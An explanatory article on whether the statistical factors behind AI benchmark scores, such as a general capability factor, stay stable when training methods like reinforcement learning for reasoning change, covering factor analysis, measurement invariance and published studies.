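# Do the factors behind AI benchmark scores stay stable when training methods change?

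## What is a capability factor, and what could change about it?

A capability factor is an unobserved quantity on which AI models differ. Researchers infer it from how scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, such as five hundred mathematics problems scored by the percentage solved. When a company releases a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, it often publishes results on twenty or so benchmarks. A model that scores well on one usually scores well on most of the others, so a few factors, sometimes just one, can summarise most of the results.

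The method comes from psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman found that schoolchildren's marks in seemingly unrelated subjects correlated positively, and he proposed that one general mental ability, g, lay behind them. For AI, the method gives a compact description of how models differ. It also lets an evaluator take a new model's scores on a few benchmarks (its seed scores), estimate its factor value from those, and predict its unmeasured scores. These predictions rely on a relationship learned from older models, which may not hold for new ones because developers keep changing how they train them.

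### From a score matrix to a factor

The analysis starts from a score matrix, a table with models as rows, benchmarks as columns and scores in the cells. The small example below uses six models and four benchmarks from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. MMLU tests general knowledge with multiple-choice questions, DROP tests reading, MATH-500 tests mathematics, and LiveCodeBench tests contest-style programming.

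| Model | MMLU | DROP | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.2 | 83.7 | 74.6 | 32.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.3 | 88.3 | 78.3 | 38.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88.5 | 91.6 | 90.2 | 36.2 |
| o1-mini | 85.2 | 83.9 | 90.0 | 53.8 |
| o1 | 91.8 | 90.2 | 96.4 | 63.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 65.9 |

The bottom three are reasoning models, which their developers trained to write out long reasoning before answering. Most of that training was reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

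A correlation measures how closely two columns move together across models, from −1 (one rises as the other falls) through 0 to 1 (perfect agreement). All six pairs of columns here correlate positively. Mathematics and programming correlate at 0.85, knowledge and reading at 0.80, and reading and programming at only 0.38. Six models are far too few for these figures to be reliable, but correlations in larger matrices also tend to be positive. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) gives an average correlation of 0.56 for the 34 tasks and 29 models in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), the first study to apply factor analysis to language models.

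Two techniques turn correlations into factors. The first, principal component analysis (PCA), makes no assumption about where the scores come from. The analyst standardises each column, so that every benchmark has the same mean and the same spread, then finds the weighted sum of columns that varies most from model to model. That sum is the first principal component. The next component is the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variance while being uncorrelated with the first. For the six models above, the weights in the first component are nearly equal (0.50, 0.49, 0.53 and 0.48), and it holds 72 per cent of the variance in the standardised scores, a percentage called the first component share. The second component holds a further 19 per cent. Its weights for knowledge and reading have the opposite sign to those for mathematics and programming, and it puts the three reasoning models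 on one side of zero and the other three models on the other.

Factor analysis starts instead from a claim about how each score arises:

score = intercept + loading × factor + remainder

The intercept is the expected benchmark score of a model at the factor's zero point, which analysts usually set at the average of the models studied. The loading is how strongly the score depends on the factor. The remainder is everything else that affects this model's score on this benchmark, such as luck or a prompt format the model handles badly. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, write the equation in this form for a single question in a psychological test, but it also applies to a whole benchmark. With several factors, the right-hand side has one loading-times-factor term for each.

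The first component of the matrix above can stand in for the factor, with one unit equal to one standard deviation among the six models. On LiveCodeBench, the intercept is 48.5 and the loading is 10.8 points, so a model one unit above average should score about 59. On MMLU, the intercept is 88.6 and the loading is only 1.9 points, because the six models hardly differ there. DeepSeek-V3 has a factor score of almost exactly zero, so its expected LiveCodeBench score is about 49. Its actual score is 36.2, which leaves a remainder of about −13.

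PCA and factor analysis also treat the remainder differently. As Kearns explains, using PCA as a model of capabilities amounts to setting the remainder in the factor equation to zero. PCA treats all variance as shared, so variance specific to individual benchmarks gets mixed into the components. Factor analysis estimates a separate error variance for each benchmark and assigns the benchmark-specific variance to it. AI researchers use both techniques, which usually give similar results when benchmarks correlate strongly, but the share of variance explained by the first principal component is not quite the same quantity as a share of variance from factor analysis.

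When every benchmark loads positively on one factor, researchers call it a general factor, or g in some papers. Studies regularly find one. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a factor analysis of 156 models on ten benchmarks in which one factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance and every loading exceeded 0.76. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a study of recent frontier models, the first principal component accounted for 79.4 per cent of the variance.

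None of this shows what the factor is. Kearns warns that it may largely be a proxy for model size, since bigger models do better on nearly everything. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, contrasts two explanations for why scores rise together. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay for work on each. Benchmark scores look roughly the same in both worlds, but a general factor that rests on one ability should survive most changes in training method. One that rests on developers' habit of improving everything at once could weaken as soon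 as a new method makes some skills much cheaper to improve than others.

### How developers train a model

Training begins with pretraining, by far the largest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous general corpus. This produces a base model, which *Controllable AI* (2026) describes as fluent and broadly knowledgeable but not yet adapted to any particular task. All training after this stage is called post-training.

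Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, usually comes next. Developers train the base model on a much smaller, curated set of requests paired with good answers, so that it produces similar answers. According to *Controllable AI*, this stage adds little capability and mainly shapes how the model responds. Even if that is right, it could still change benchmark scores a good deal, because a model that can solve a problem gets no credit if its response doesn't follow the required format.

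Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of responses instead of on example responses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard procedure. An instruction-tuned model generates several responses to the same request, people rank them, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response people will prefer. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for diverging too far from the starting model. OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose answers people preferred to those of much larger base models, made the method prominent in 2022.

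Where a program can check the answer, the reward model becomes unnecessary. A mathematics problem has a known result and a piece of code either passes its tests or fails them. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the practical reason for preferring such rewards: every prompt in its training set allows an automatic check, so no noisy reward model can distort the training signal. DeepSeek used the approach in an almost pure form for R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1. For each question the model wrote sixteen answers. A rule gave each one a reward for being correct and for keeping to the required format, and the training algorithm compared each reward with the group's average:

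advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

If the reward counted only correctness and four of the sixteen answers were right, each right answer would get an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning. Even so, the model's answers grew steadily longer, and its accuracy on AIME, an American high-school competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

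Distillation trains one model on the output of another. DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller models on about 800,000 samples prepared with the help of its larger models, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the fine-tuned models outperformed the original instruction-tuned versions. A small model can gain skill at mathematics this way without going through reinforcement learning itself.

Actual pipelines mix and repeat these stages. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model pretrained on 7.1 trillion tokens (word fragments), then trained on roughly 100 billion more with an emphasis on science and reasoning. After that came instruction tuning, training on preferences, reinforcement learning, and finally distillation from several teacher models. A training paradigm is the dominant recipe of a period, such as scaled pretraining or, more recently, reinforcement learning for reasoning.

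### Four things a new method can change

The factor equation separates the possible effects of a new training method, and these effects have very different consequences for forecasting new models from old ones.

The method may change only models' factor values, placing newer models further along the same scale. Forecasts still work in this case, because the new value shows up in the seed scores and the old intercepts and loadings still convert it into the right predictions.

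A new training method may change intercepts. If developers train directly on the kind of task in one benchmark, new models will score higher on it than older models with the same factor value. Sühr and colleagues give the example of MMLU, which has 1,763 questions on law and only 303 on chemistry. Fine-tuning a model on law would raise its average score, but they call it absurd to conclude that its general intelligence had increased. A forecast that uses the old intercept will be off by the same number of points for every new model. If the benchmark is one of the seeds, the estimated factor value will be wrong too.

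Loadings can change as well. A one-unit increase in the factor may raise a benchmark score by more or less than it did before. The increase is smaller, for example, when most models approach a perfect score. When a loading changes, the forecast error grows with a model's distance from the factor's zero point, so it can be large for the strongest models.

The number of factors can change when a training method weakens the correlation between skills that used to improve together. A single value per model then no longer determines its expected scores, and the old equation has no term for the added factor. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* (Cintron, Matthay and McCoach, 2023), a study of a depression questionnaire, treats this as the most serious failure, because two groups' scores on a scale can't be compared if the groups differ in their factors.

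In psychology, measurement invariance means that loadings and intercepts are the same in two groups. Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers cannot assume this even among language models, because developers fine-tune them to different degrees on different data.

### The arrival of reasoning models

The question became pressing when a change in training recipe raised mathematics and programming scores sharply relative to other skills. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are convenient to compare because DeepSeek built both on the same pretrained base model. R1 is about 1.26 units higher than V3 on the one-factor scale fitted above. Multiplying that difference by each benchmark's loading gives the gain that a single factor implies for that benchmark.

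| Benchmark | Loading (points per unit) | Gain implied by the factor | Actual gain, V3 to R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| DROP | 2.8 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| MATH-500 | 7.7 | 9.7 | 7.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 10.8 | 13.5 | 29.7 |

The programming score rose by more than twice the implied amount. Half of the models used to estimate these loadings are reasoning models, which probably makes the gap look smaller than it would on a scale fitted to older models alone.

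Raw gains differed partly because some benchmarks left little room for improvement. A model that scores 88.5 on MMLU cannot gain thirty points. But SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, left ample room, and the score rose only from 24.9 per cent for V3 to 30.1 for R1, while the AIME score doubled from 39.2 to 79.8. On SWE-bench Verified, which draws on real-world software problems, R1 improved on V3 by about seven points, from 42.0 to 49.2. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes R1's limited progress in software engineering to the small amount of reinforcement-learning data of that kind. Gains seem to have followed the training data more closely than a broad "coding ability" would suggest.

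Scores from intermediate versions of R1 also support this. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the report, lists them by training stage. Reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning raised AIME from 59.0 to 74.0 but lowered Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares answers to open-ended requests, from 77.0 to 73.2. The final stage, which added rewards for helpfulness, raised Arena-Hard from 75.6 to 92.3 and AIME by less than two points. Because each stage affects some benchmarks much more than others, the correlations among benchmarks depend partly on how much of each stage developers apply.

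In the six-model matrix, o1-mini has the lowest MMLU score, yet it beats the best of the three non-reasoning models by fifteen points in programming. A single factor can't produce both results with positive loadings and unchanged intercepts unless the remainders are very large. Reinforcement learning may have raised the intercepts for mathematics and programming, or it may have brought out a separate reasoning factor on which older models barely differed. The general factor may also have stayed largely the same, with o1-mini as an exception. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), for example, still places reasoning models on a single general scale and finds that progress along it sped up from mid-2024, though three of its five benchmarks test mathematics or programming. Choosing among these explanations requires many more models from before and after the change in training, and a reasonably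 firm idea of which factors existed before it.

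## What factors have been found in benchmark scores?

Different studies have found one, three and eight factors in language models' benchmark scores. These counts depend heavily on which models and benchmarks the researchers included and on how their methods divided the benchmarks' shared variance, so they are less contradictory than they look.

### Three factors in 29 early models

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed results from HELM, a collection of tests that Stanford researchers ran on many models under the same conditions. The 29 models were released between 2020 and early 2023 and include several sizes of GPT-3 and InstructGPT. Burnell's team kept 27 tasks after dropping those with too many missing scores or no clear link to a cognitive ability. Using a procedure that weighs fit against simplicity, they settled on three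 factors and named them after the tasks with the highest loadings. Comprehension covers answering questions about a passage and summarising news articles. Reasoning covers mathematical word problems and abstract patterns. Language modelling is the ability to predict the next word of a text.

Together the three factors account for 82 per cent of the variance. They overlap, as comprehension correlates with both reasoning (0.51) and language modelling (0.43). Larger models scored higher on all three. Instruction-tuned models tended to score higher on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but lower on language modelling (−0.50). The lower language modelling scores make sense, since instruction tuning moves a model away from imitating ordinary text.

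The evidence for exactly these three factors is weak. RMSEA, a common measure of fit, compares the observed correlations with those the factors imply. Psychologists usually regard values above 0.08 as poor, and here it was 0.26. Another weakness is that the reasoning factor mostly separates two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, from the rest. In the published factor scores, both are more than three standard deviations above the average on reasoning, and only one other model is at least one above it. The two models account for 78 per cent of the variance in the reasoning scores. Both had instruction tuning, but so did three smaller InstructGPT models that scored about half a standard deviation below average. A second analysis, using a Bayesian method better suited to small samples, grouped the tasks similarly, though it used the same 29 models.

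### A general factor in larger samples

The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models run by Hugging Face, later made much larger samples possible. In *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, Ilić (2023) analysed all 1,232 models then listed. Ilić excluded tests on which too many models scored near chance, which left just over twenty, all but three of them subjects within MMLU. One factor accounted for 85 per cent of the variance, and adding a second raised the total only to 87 per cent. In a separate analysis of 88 models on GLUE, an older set of language-understanding tests, one factor also accounted for 85 per cent of the variance.

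The factor barely depended on which tests went into it. Ilić repeatedly drew two non-overlapping sets of ten tests and estimated the factor from each, and the models' two values correlated at 0.99 on average. But most of these tests are multiple-choice exams from a single source, so the result mainly shows stability across similar tests. TruthfulQA, one of the few tests from elsewhere, checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. It had the lowest loading, 0.57.

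Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, chose their models and tests more carefully. They kept only 591 of 3,862 leaderboard entries because many were slight variants of one another. Their 12 tests cover mathematics, common sense, reading and knowledge, and the average correlation between tests was 0.73. They expected four broad abilities with a general factor above them, as in a leading theory of human intelligence, but that factor model produced negative variances, which are impossible. Models with one or two factors fitted the data poorly.

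In the model Ilić and Gignac finally accepted, all 12 tests load on a general factor, and only the knowledge and reading tests also load on a nested factor. The model allows extra correlations within three pairs of very similar tests, such as two school history exams. The general factor accounts for 66 per cent of the variance. The nested factor covers only what the knowledge and reading tests share beyond the general factor, so it is misleading to call this a two-factor model. Ilić and Gignac had already rejected an ordinary two-factor model.

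The 66 and 85 per cent figures are average squared loadings. On standardised scores, a squared loading is the share of a test's variance that the factor accounts for. In the earlier analysis, a single factor accounted for everything that a set of similar exams had in common. In the later one, the nested factor accounted for part of what the knowledge and reading tests shared, and five of the 12 tests were mathematical. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that the general factor weakened between 2023 and 2024.

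### High loadings with a poor fit

In *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, Federiakin (2025) fitted a single factor to the scores of 3,792 models on six benchmarks from the same leaderboard. The standardised loadings ranged from 0.65 for TruthfulQA to almost 1 for ARC, a set of school science questions. The single factor fit the scores poorly, with an RMSEA of 0.30, even though the loadings were high.

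Both results can hold at once because a loading measures how closely one benchmark follows the factor, whereas a good fit requires the factor to reproduce the correlation between every pair of benchmarks. If two benchmarks had only the factor in common, their correlation would equal the product of their standardised loadings. For TruthfulQA and HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, that product is 0.61, but the actual correlation is about 0.46, as estimated from Federiakin's revised model. For MMLU and GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the product is 0.68 and the actual correlation is about 0.78. Models that score higher on MMLU than the factor predicts therefore tend to do the same on GSM8K, which Federiakin attributes to the science and mathematics questions in MMLU.

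Allowing for these two leftover correlations lowered RMSEA only to 0.21. SRMR, which summarises the typical gap between observed and implied correlations, was a tolerable 0.054 even for the plain one-factor model. One factor thus roughly reproduces most correlations but misses a few by a wide margin. That may be good enough for ranking models overall, but it is riskier for predicting mathematics scores, because the leftover correlation between MMLU and GSM8K could grow if developers began to train heavily on mathematics.

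Hugging Face later replaced the six benchmarks with harder ones. After correction for guessing, a single factor fitted the scores of 1,543 models on the new set better than it had fitted the old scores (RMSEA 0.09), although most of its loadings were lower. The loading was 0.97 for BIG-Bench Hard, a mixture of difficult reasoning tasks, but only 0.59 for IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit formatting instructions, and 0.57 for competition mathematics.

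### Eight uncorrelated factors

In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) ran 60 instruction-tuned models on 44 tasks and extracted eight factors. The factor labels include general language understanding, long-document comprehension, specialised knowledge and graduate-level reasoning. The researchers used two language models to suggest the labels, and some fit loosely. For example, MMLU loads most strongly on a factor named for fine-grained entailment and bias.

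The large number of factors comes partly from the method. After extracting factors, an analyst can rotate them, which changes the loadings without changing how well the factors reproduce the correlations. Maimon and colleagues used a rotation that keeps factors uncorrelated and is designed to give each task high loadings on only a few of them. This spreads any variance shared by all the tasks across the eight factors. Ilić avoided such rotations because they make it mathematically impossible to extract a general factor. Finding eight uncorrelated factors is therefore not evidence against a general factor.

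The eight factors were fairly stable within this sample. When the researchers removed 30 per cent of the models at random, each factor reappeared within 14 degrees of its original direction. Changing the technique had a larger effect. Model rankings from factor analysis and principal component analysis correlated at only 0.49 to 0.73, whereas Ilić's two versions of the general factor, one from each technique, correlated at 0.99. The choice of technique seems to matter little for the general factor but a good deal for the smaller ones.

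### How Epoch AI puts models on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, starts from the assumption that one number can describe a model's general capability. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the scores on each benchmark:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a slope and a difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, models with capabilities of 150, 160 and 170 should score 73, 88 and 95 per cent. Equal steps in capability bring smaller gains as scores approach 100 per cent. In the factor equation, the slope is the loading, and the intercept is minus the slope times the difficulty. The loading and intercept apply to a transformed score that has no ceiling.

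Epoch AI estimates all capabilities, slopes and difficulties together, so nobody has to decide in advance which benchmarks are hard. Models that have no benchmarks in common can be compared through other models that share some with each. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model needs at least four benchmark scores to receive an index value. Epoch also publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. A model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general index of 160. A shift towards mathematical training could show up in gaps like this, even while the general index keeps rising smoothly.

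The evidence for a single scale is that benchmarks tend to rank models similarly. Rank correlation measures how similarly two benchmarks order the models they have in common, and Epoch AI found a median of 0.73 across pairs of 17 benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. This small difference suggests that subject matter has only a modest effect on the ranking. However, some pairs had as few as five models in common, which makes their correlations very uncertain.

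In a separate analysis for Epoch AI, Greg Burnham applied principal component analysis to the data behind the index, using only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component explained about half the variance and gave every benchmark a positive weight. The second component was only slightly larger than one produced by random data of the same shape. It gave positive weights to tasks in which a model operates a computer or does office work, and negative weights to video understanding, visual puzzles and the hardest mathematics problems. Burnham called the component "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

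### Why the results differ

The percentages in these studies measure different things. The two figures for Federiakin in the table below come from squaring and averaging the published loadings.

| Study | Data | Share of variance | What the share measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models, 27 tasks | 33% | Largest of three factors that may correlate |
| Ilić | 1,232 models, mostly MMLU subjects | 85% | The only factor |
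| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | 66% | General factor, alongside a nested one |
| Federiakin, old leaderboard | 3,792 models, 6 benchmarks | 77% | The only factor |
| Federiakin, new leaderboard | 1,543 models, 6 benchmarks | 54% | The only factor |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 models, 44 tasks | 85% | Cut-off for all eight factors together |
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks from 2023 on | About 50% | First principal component |

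The two leaderboard versions are the fairest to compare, because the same researcher analysed both with much the same method. The single factor's share fell from 77 to 54 per cent. But Hugging Face had changed all six benchmarks, and the models differed too, so we can't tell from the drop whether newer models' abilities had become less closely linked.

Correlations between benchmarks also depend heavily on how many years the sample covers. Suppose a sample contains two equally large generations of models, and two benchmarks are uncorrelated within each generation. If the newer generation's average is three standard deviations higher on both, the correlation across all the models is 0.69. General progress alone could therefore produce a correlation as high as the ones Epoch AI reports between categories. Epoch gives a similar warning about its own figures. Its data for METR's time-horizon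 test, which measures how long a task AI can complete, cover models from 2019 to late 2025, whereas its data for one long-context reading benchmark cover only models released since December 2024. Models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* addresses this by analysing periods separately.

Factor analysis also cannot detect an ability on which the models in the sample barely differ. The ADeLe Team, which rates tasks on 18 predefined capabilities, considers this a main reason the studies disagree. If nearly all models of a generation have an ability, or nearly all lack it, it explains none of the differences between them and no factor appears. The team has its own method to promote, but the argument is sound. It means that a reasoning factor could appear when some developers adopt reinforcement learning and disappear once they all have,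 even if the relationships between the underlying abilities stay the same.

The team also objects that the ECI scale depends on which models and benchmarks are in the data. Epoch AI acknowledges that a model's ECI value may shift slightly as new results arrive, even if its own benchmark scores stay the same.

Ilić's leaderboard data had almost no missing scores, but the matrix behind the ECI has many, because nobody runs every model on every benchmark. Before the component analysis, Burnham filled each gap with a weighted average of scores from the five most similar models. Filled-in scores follow patterns already in the matrix, so they may make it look more orderly than real scores would. Burnham also merged each model's reasoning settings and kept its best score on each benchmark. This is reasonable for measuring a model's best performance, but it removes the contrast between answering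 directly and reasoning at length, which might otherwise have formed its own component.

The factors found also depend on whether an analysis accounts for model size. Kearns suspects that the general factor is largely a proxy for size, and makes the same objection to the component-based forecasting method of Ruan and colleagues. In Kearns's alternative, size influences capabilities, which in turn influence scores. On leaderboard data, this approach removed the dominant factor and better predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fit. Other results suggest that the general factor reflects more than parameter count, the usual measure of size. Parameter count correlated with the general factor at 0.48 in Ilić's sample and 0.54 in Ilić and Gignac's, which is less than a third of the variance in each case. Part of the rest may reflect how much data developers used in training.

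### Deep and contingent explanations

None of these analyses can show whether the general factor is "deep" (one underlying ability) or "contingent" (separate abilities that developers improve together). Burnham, who drew this distinction, points out that there are examples of both in AI. Early large language models learned to predict web text and outperformed specialised systems on many language tasks, while AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else.

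The two explanations predict different results when developers start using reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. If the deep explanation is right, the training raises the one underlying ability. Scores in law, reading and computer use should then rise too, each in proportion to its loading, and the old factor equation should still predict them. If the contingent explanation is right, only mathematics scores should rise until developers train models in the other areas as well.

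A score matrix alone would count against the deep explanation if it showed the general factor weakening while models still spanned a similar range of ability. If the factor stayed strong, the matrix couldn't show which explanation is right, because developers can keep separate abilities rising together by applying a new method to every skill at once. Burnham expects them to have the money and computing power to do this for some time.

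Burnham regards the second component as weak evidence for the contingent view. Anthropic concentrated on coding and on tasks that a model carries out by itself over many steps, and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on training tasks for particular industries may be stronger evidence, since a single underlying ability would make much of that training unnecessary. But developers might buy these tasks even if the resulting skills spread widely to other tasks.

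As a more direct test, Burnham suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, making sure no model has trained on its questions, and checking whether scores on it follow the general component. It is hard to know what is unusual for a model when its developer does not publish the training data. Benchmarks on which leading models do badly also attract more attention, so a search for unusual ones could easily turn up too many that seem to break the pattern.

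## How can one tell whether a factor structure has changed?

A change in the number of factors, or in the share of variance explained by the first component, is only weak evidence that a new training method has altered how abilities relate, because both figures also depend on which models are in the sample. A stricter test is to fit the factor equation separately to models trained the old way and models trained the new way, then check which parts match. Psychologists developed this procedure to check whether a test works the same way for different groups of people.

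### Measurement invariance, step by step

Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, gives the definition that Sühr and colleagues later applied to language models:

F(scores | factor value, group) = F(scores | factor value)

The distribution of scores, F, should be the same for all models with the same factor value, whichever group they belong to. Newer models may still be far more capable than older ones, as long as an old and a new model with the same factor value are equally likely to get any particular score.

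Researchers usually test this in steps. They start with an equation in which each group has its own values:

score = intercept (group) + loading (group) × factor + remainder (group)

They then require more and more of it to match.

| Step | What must match | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The number of factors, and which benchmarks load on each | The benchmarks measure different abilities in the two groups |
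| Metric | Loadings | One unit of the factor is worth more points in one group |
| Scalar | Intercepts | Models with equal factor values have different expected scores |
| Strict | The variance of the remainder | Scores follow the factor more closely in one group |

*Comparing RMSEA-Based Indices for Assessing Measurement Invariance in Confirmatory Factor Models* explains that the order of the steps matters because, if the groups fail the configural step, they have no common set of factors whose loadings an analyst could compare. Few researchers go on to the strict step. The first three steps establish the equal loadings and intercepts needed to forecast expected scores.

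Which parameters must be equal across groups depends on what is being compared. According to *Measuring Cross-Cultural Supernatural Beliefs with Self- and Peer-Reports*, equal loadings are enough to compare how strongly factors correlate in two groups. Comparing the groups' average factor values also requires equal intercepts, as *The latent structure of depressive symptoms* notes. With only equal loadings, an analyst could show that mathematics and reading are as closely related in reasoning models as in older ones, but not how much more capable the reasoning models are.

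Each added requirement makes the fit worse, and the analyst has to judge whether chance could explain the change. The usual measure of misfit is chi-square. When an equation is correct, chi-square should on average equal its degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent checks that the data provide. Meredith illustrates this with 12 cognitive tests taken by 86 women and 71 men in their early fifties. With equal loadings but some different intercepts, three factors fitted well (a chi-square of 143 for 129 degrees of freedom). Forcing the intercepts to be equal added eight degrees of freedom but raised chi-square to 191. Men and women with the same factor values therefore had different expected scores on some tests. One was a test of general information, where Meredith thinks the difference almost surely arose because the men had more education.

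Meredith also pooled the men and women into one sample and ignored sex. Three factors no longer fit the data adequately, but four did. The fourth made sense only if one knew that it represented the difference between the sexes. When Meredith instead subtracted the average for each person's sex from their scores, three factors were enough again. Pooling two groups with different intercepts can therefore produce a factor that exists in neither group.

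Passing the test for one pair of groups doesn't mean that other pairs would pass. Meredith points out that invariance between men and women doesn't guarantee invariance once each sex is divided by age. Similarly, base models and instruction-tuned models might share the same equation on average even if models from two particular developers do not.

### Why fine-tuning puts invariance in doubt

Wu, Li and Zumbo warn that researchers should never assume that scores are comparable, even when they test the same people twice. In language models, the uneven fine-tuning that Sühr and colleagues point to can directly violate Meredith's condition, because a model's training data may then help predict its scores even once its factor value is known. Developers also increasingly blur the line between pretraining and fine-tuning, so base models may not be a clean baseline either.

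Human tests also have the advantage of being calibrated on a sample from a defined population, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89. There is no agreed definition of the population of language models, or of a representative sample from it. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks are still useful for ranking models, but they object to reading the scores as measurements of an ability.

This is an argument against assuming invariance, but it doesn't show that invariance fails in any particular case. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found a good deal of stability. The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, then repeated their main analyses separately for the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released later. Eight of nine results held in both halves. For example, benchmarks with the same capability label, such as reasoning,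 correlated no more closely with each other than with benchmarks that had different labels.

Desai and colleagues, however, compared rankings. If every new model gains the same amount on mathematics, the ranking of the new models stays the same, and so does its correlation with their ranking on other benchmarks. The results suggest that the broad pattern of relationships stayed the same, but we can't tell from them whether the intercepts did too.

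### A worked example with four benchmarks

Suppose four benchmarks test knowledge, reading, mathematics and code. Each benchmark's scores have a variance of 1 and a loading of 0.9 on a single factor, which therefore accounts for 0.9² = 0.81 of that variance. The remaining 0.19 is specific to that benchmark, so every pair of benchmarks correlates at 0.81. The first principal component accounts for 86 per cent of the total variance across the four.

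Now developers introduce a training method that raises scores on mathematics and code by two standard deviations. Half the models receive it, and whether a model receives it has nothing to do with its factor value. These models are now one standard deviation above the new average gain and the rest are one below, which adds 1 to the variance of both benchmarks and brings it to 2. The covariance (the unstandardised form of a correlation) between knowledge and mathematics remains 0.81, but the correlation falls:

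0.81 ÷ √(1 × 2) = 0.57

The training raises mathematics and code scores by the same amount in the same models, so their covariance rises to 1.81 and their correlation to 1.81 ÷ 2, or about 0.91. Eventually every model receives the training.

| | No model has the gain | Half have it | All have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge–reading correlation | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Knowledge–mathematics correlation | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
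| Mathematics–code correlation | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| First component share | 86% | 75% | 86% |
| Second component share | 5% | 18% | 5% |
| Average mathematics score, in old standard deviations | 0 | 1 | 2 |

In the middle column, a second component contrasts mathematics and code with knowledge and reading. It comes from pooling the two halves of the models, since all the correlations within each half are still 0.81. Separate equations for the two halves would have equal loadings and different intercepts, as in Meredith's data. An analyst could therefore mistake a temporary effect of the transition for a separate reasoning ability. Such a factor disappears once all developers have adopted the method.

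The last column shows that old forecasts can still be wrong after the general factor has returned to full strength. If a new model scores at the old average on knowledge and reading, the old equation predicts average scores on mathematics and code too, and both predictions are two standard deviations too low. If the evaluator uses mathematics and code as the seeds instead, the estimated factor value is about 2, and the equation predicts knowledge and reading scores about 1.8 standard deviations too high. With all four as seeds, the equation puts every score about one standard deviation above the old average, which is too high for knowledge and reading and too low for mathematics and code. The first component share can't reveal these errors, because they come from a change in the average scores, and standardising each period's scores removes the averages.

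A transition does not always produce a new factor. If the more capable half of the models received the training first, knowledge and mathematics would correlate at 0.82 and the first component's share of the variance would rise to 88 per cent. This may be closer to what happens in practice, since developers who can afford to build strong models can usually also afford the newest training methods.

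Correcting the forecasts requires some benchmarks whose equations have not changed. Reise, Widaman and Pugh (1993), in *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory*, treat such partial invariance as a possible basis for a common scale. In the example, we could assume that the equations for knowledge and reading stayed fixed, then estimate new intercepts for mathematics and code. But the scores alone cannot show which pair stayed fixed, because they would be exactly the same if the average factor value had risen by 2.2 units while the intercepts for knowledge and reading fell by two standard deviations. Deciding between these explanations requires other information, such as what developers trained the models on.

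### How many factors are real?

Principal component analysis returns as many components as there are benchmarks, even if the scores are random. Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn proposed in 1965, compares the components' eigenvalues with those from random data to estimate how many are larger than chance would produce. An eigenvalue is the variance of a component, on a scale where each standardised benchmark has a variance of 1, so with four benchmarks the eigenvalues add up to 4.

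The analyst generates many tables of independent random numbers, each the same size as the score matrix. Some columns still correlate by chance, so the largest eigenvalue is above 1. The analyst records the average largest eigenvalue across the tables, the average second largest and so on, or a stricter cut-off such as the value that only 5 per cent of random tables exceed. A component from the real data counts only if its eigenvalue is larger than the recorded value for the same position. Burnham's comparison of the "Claudiness" component with random data follows the same logic.

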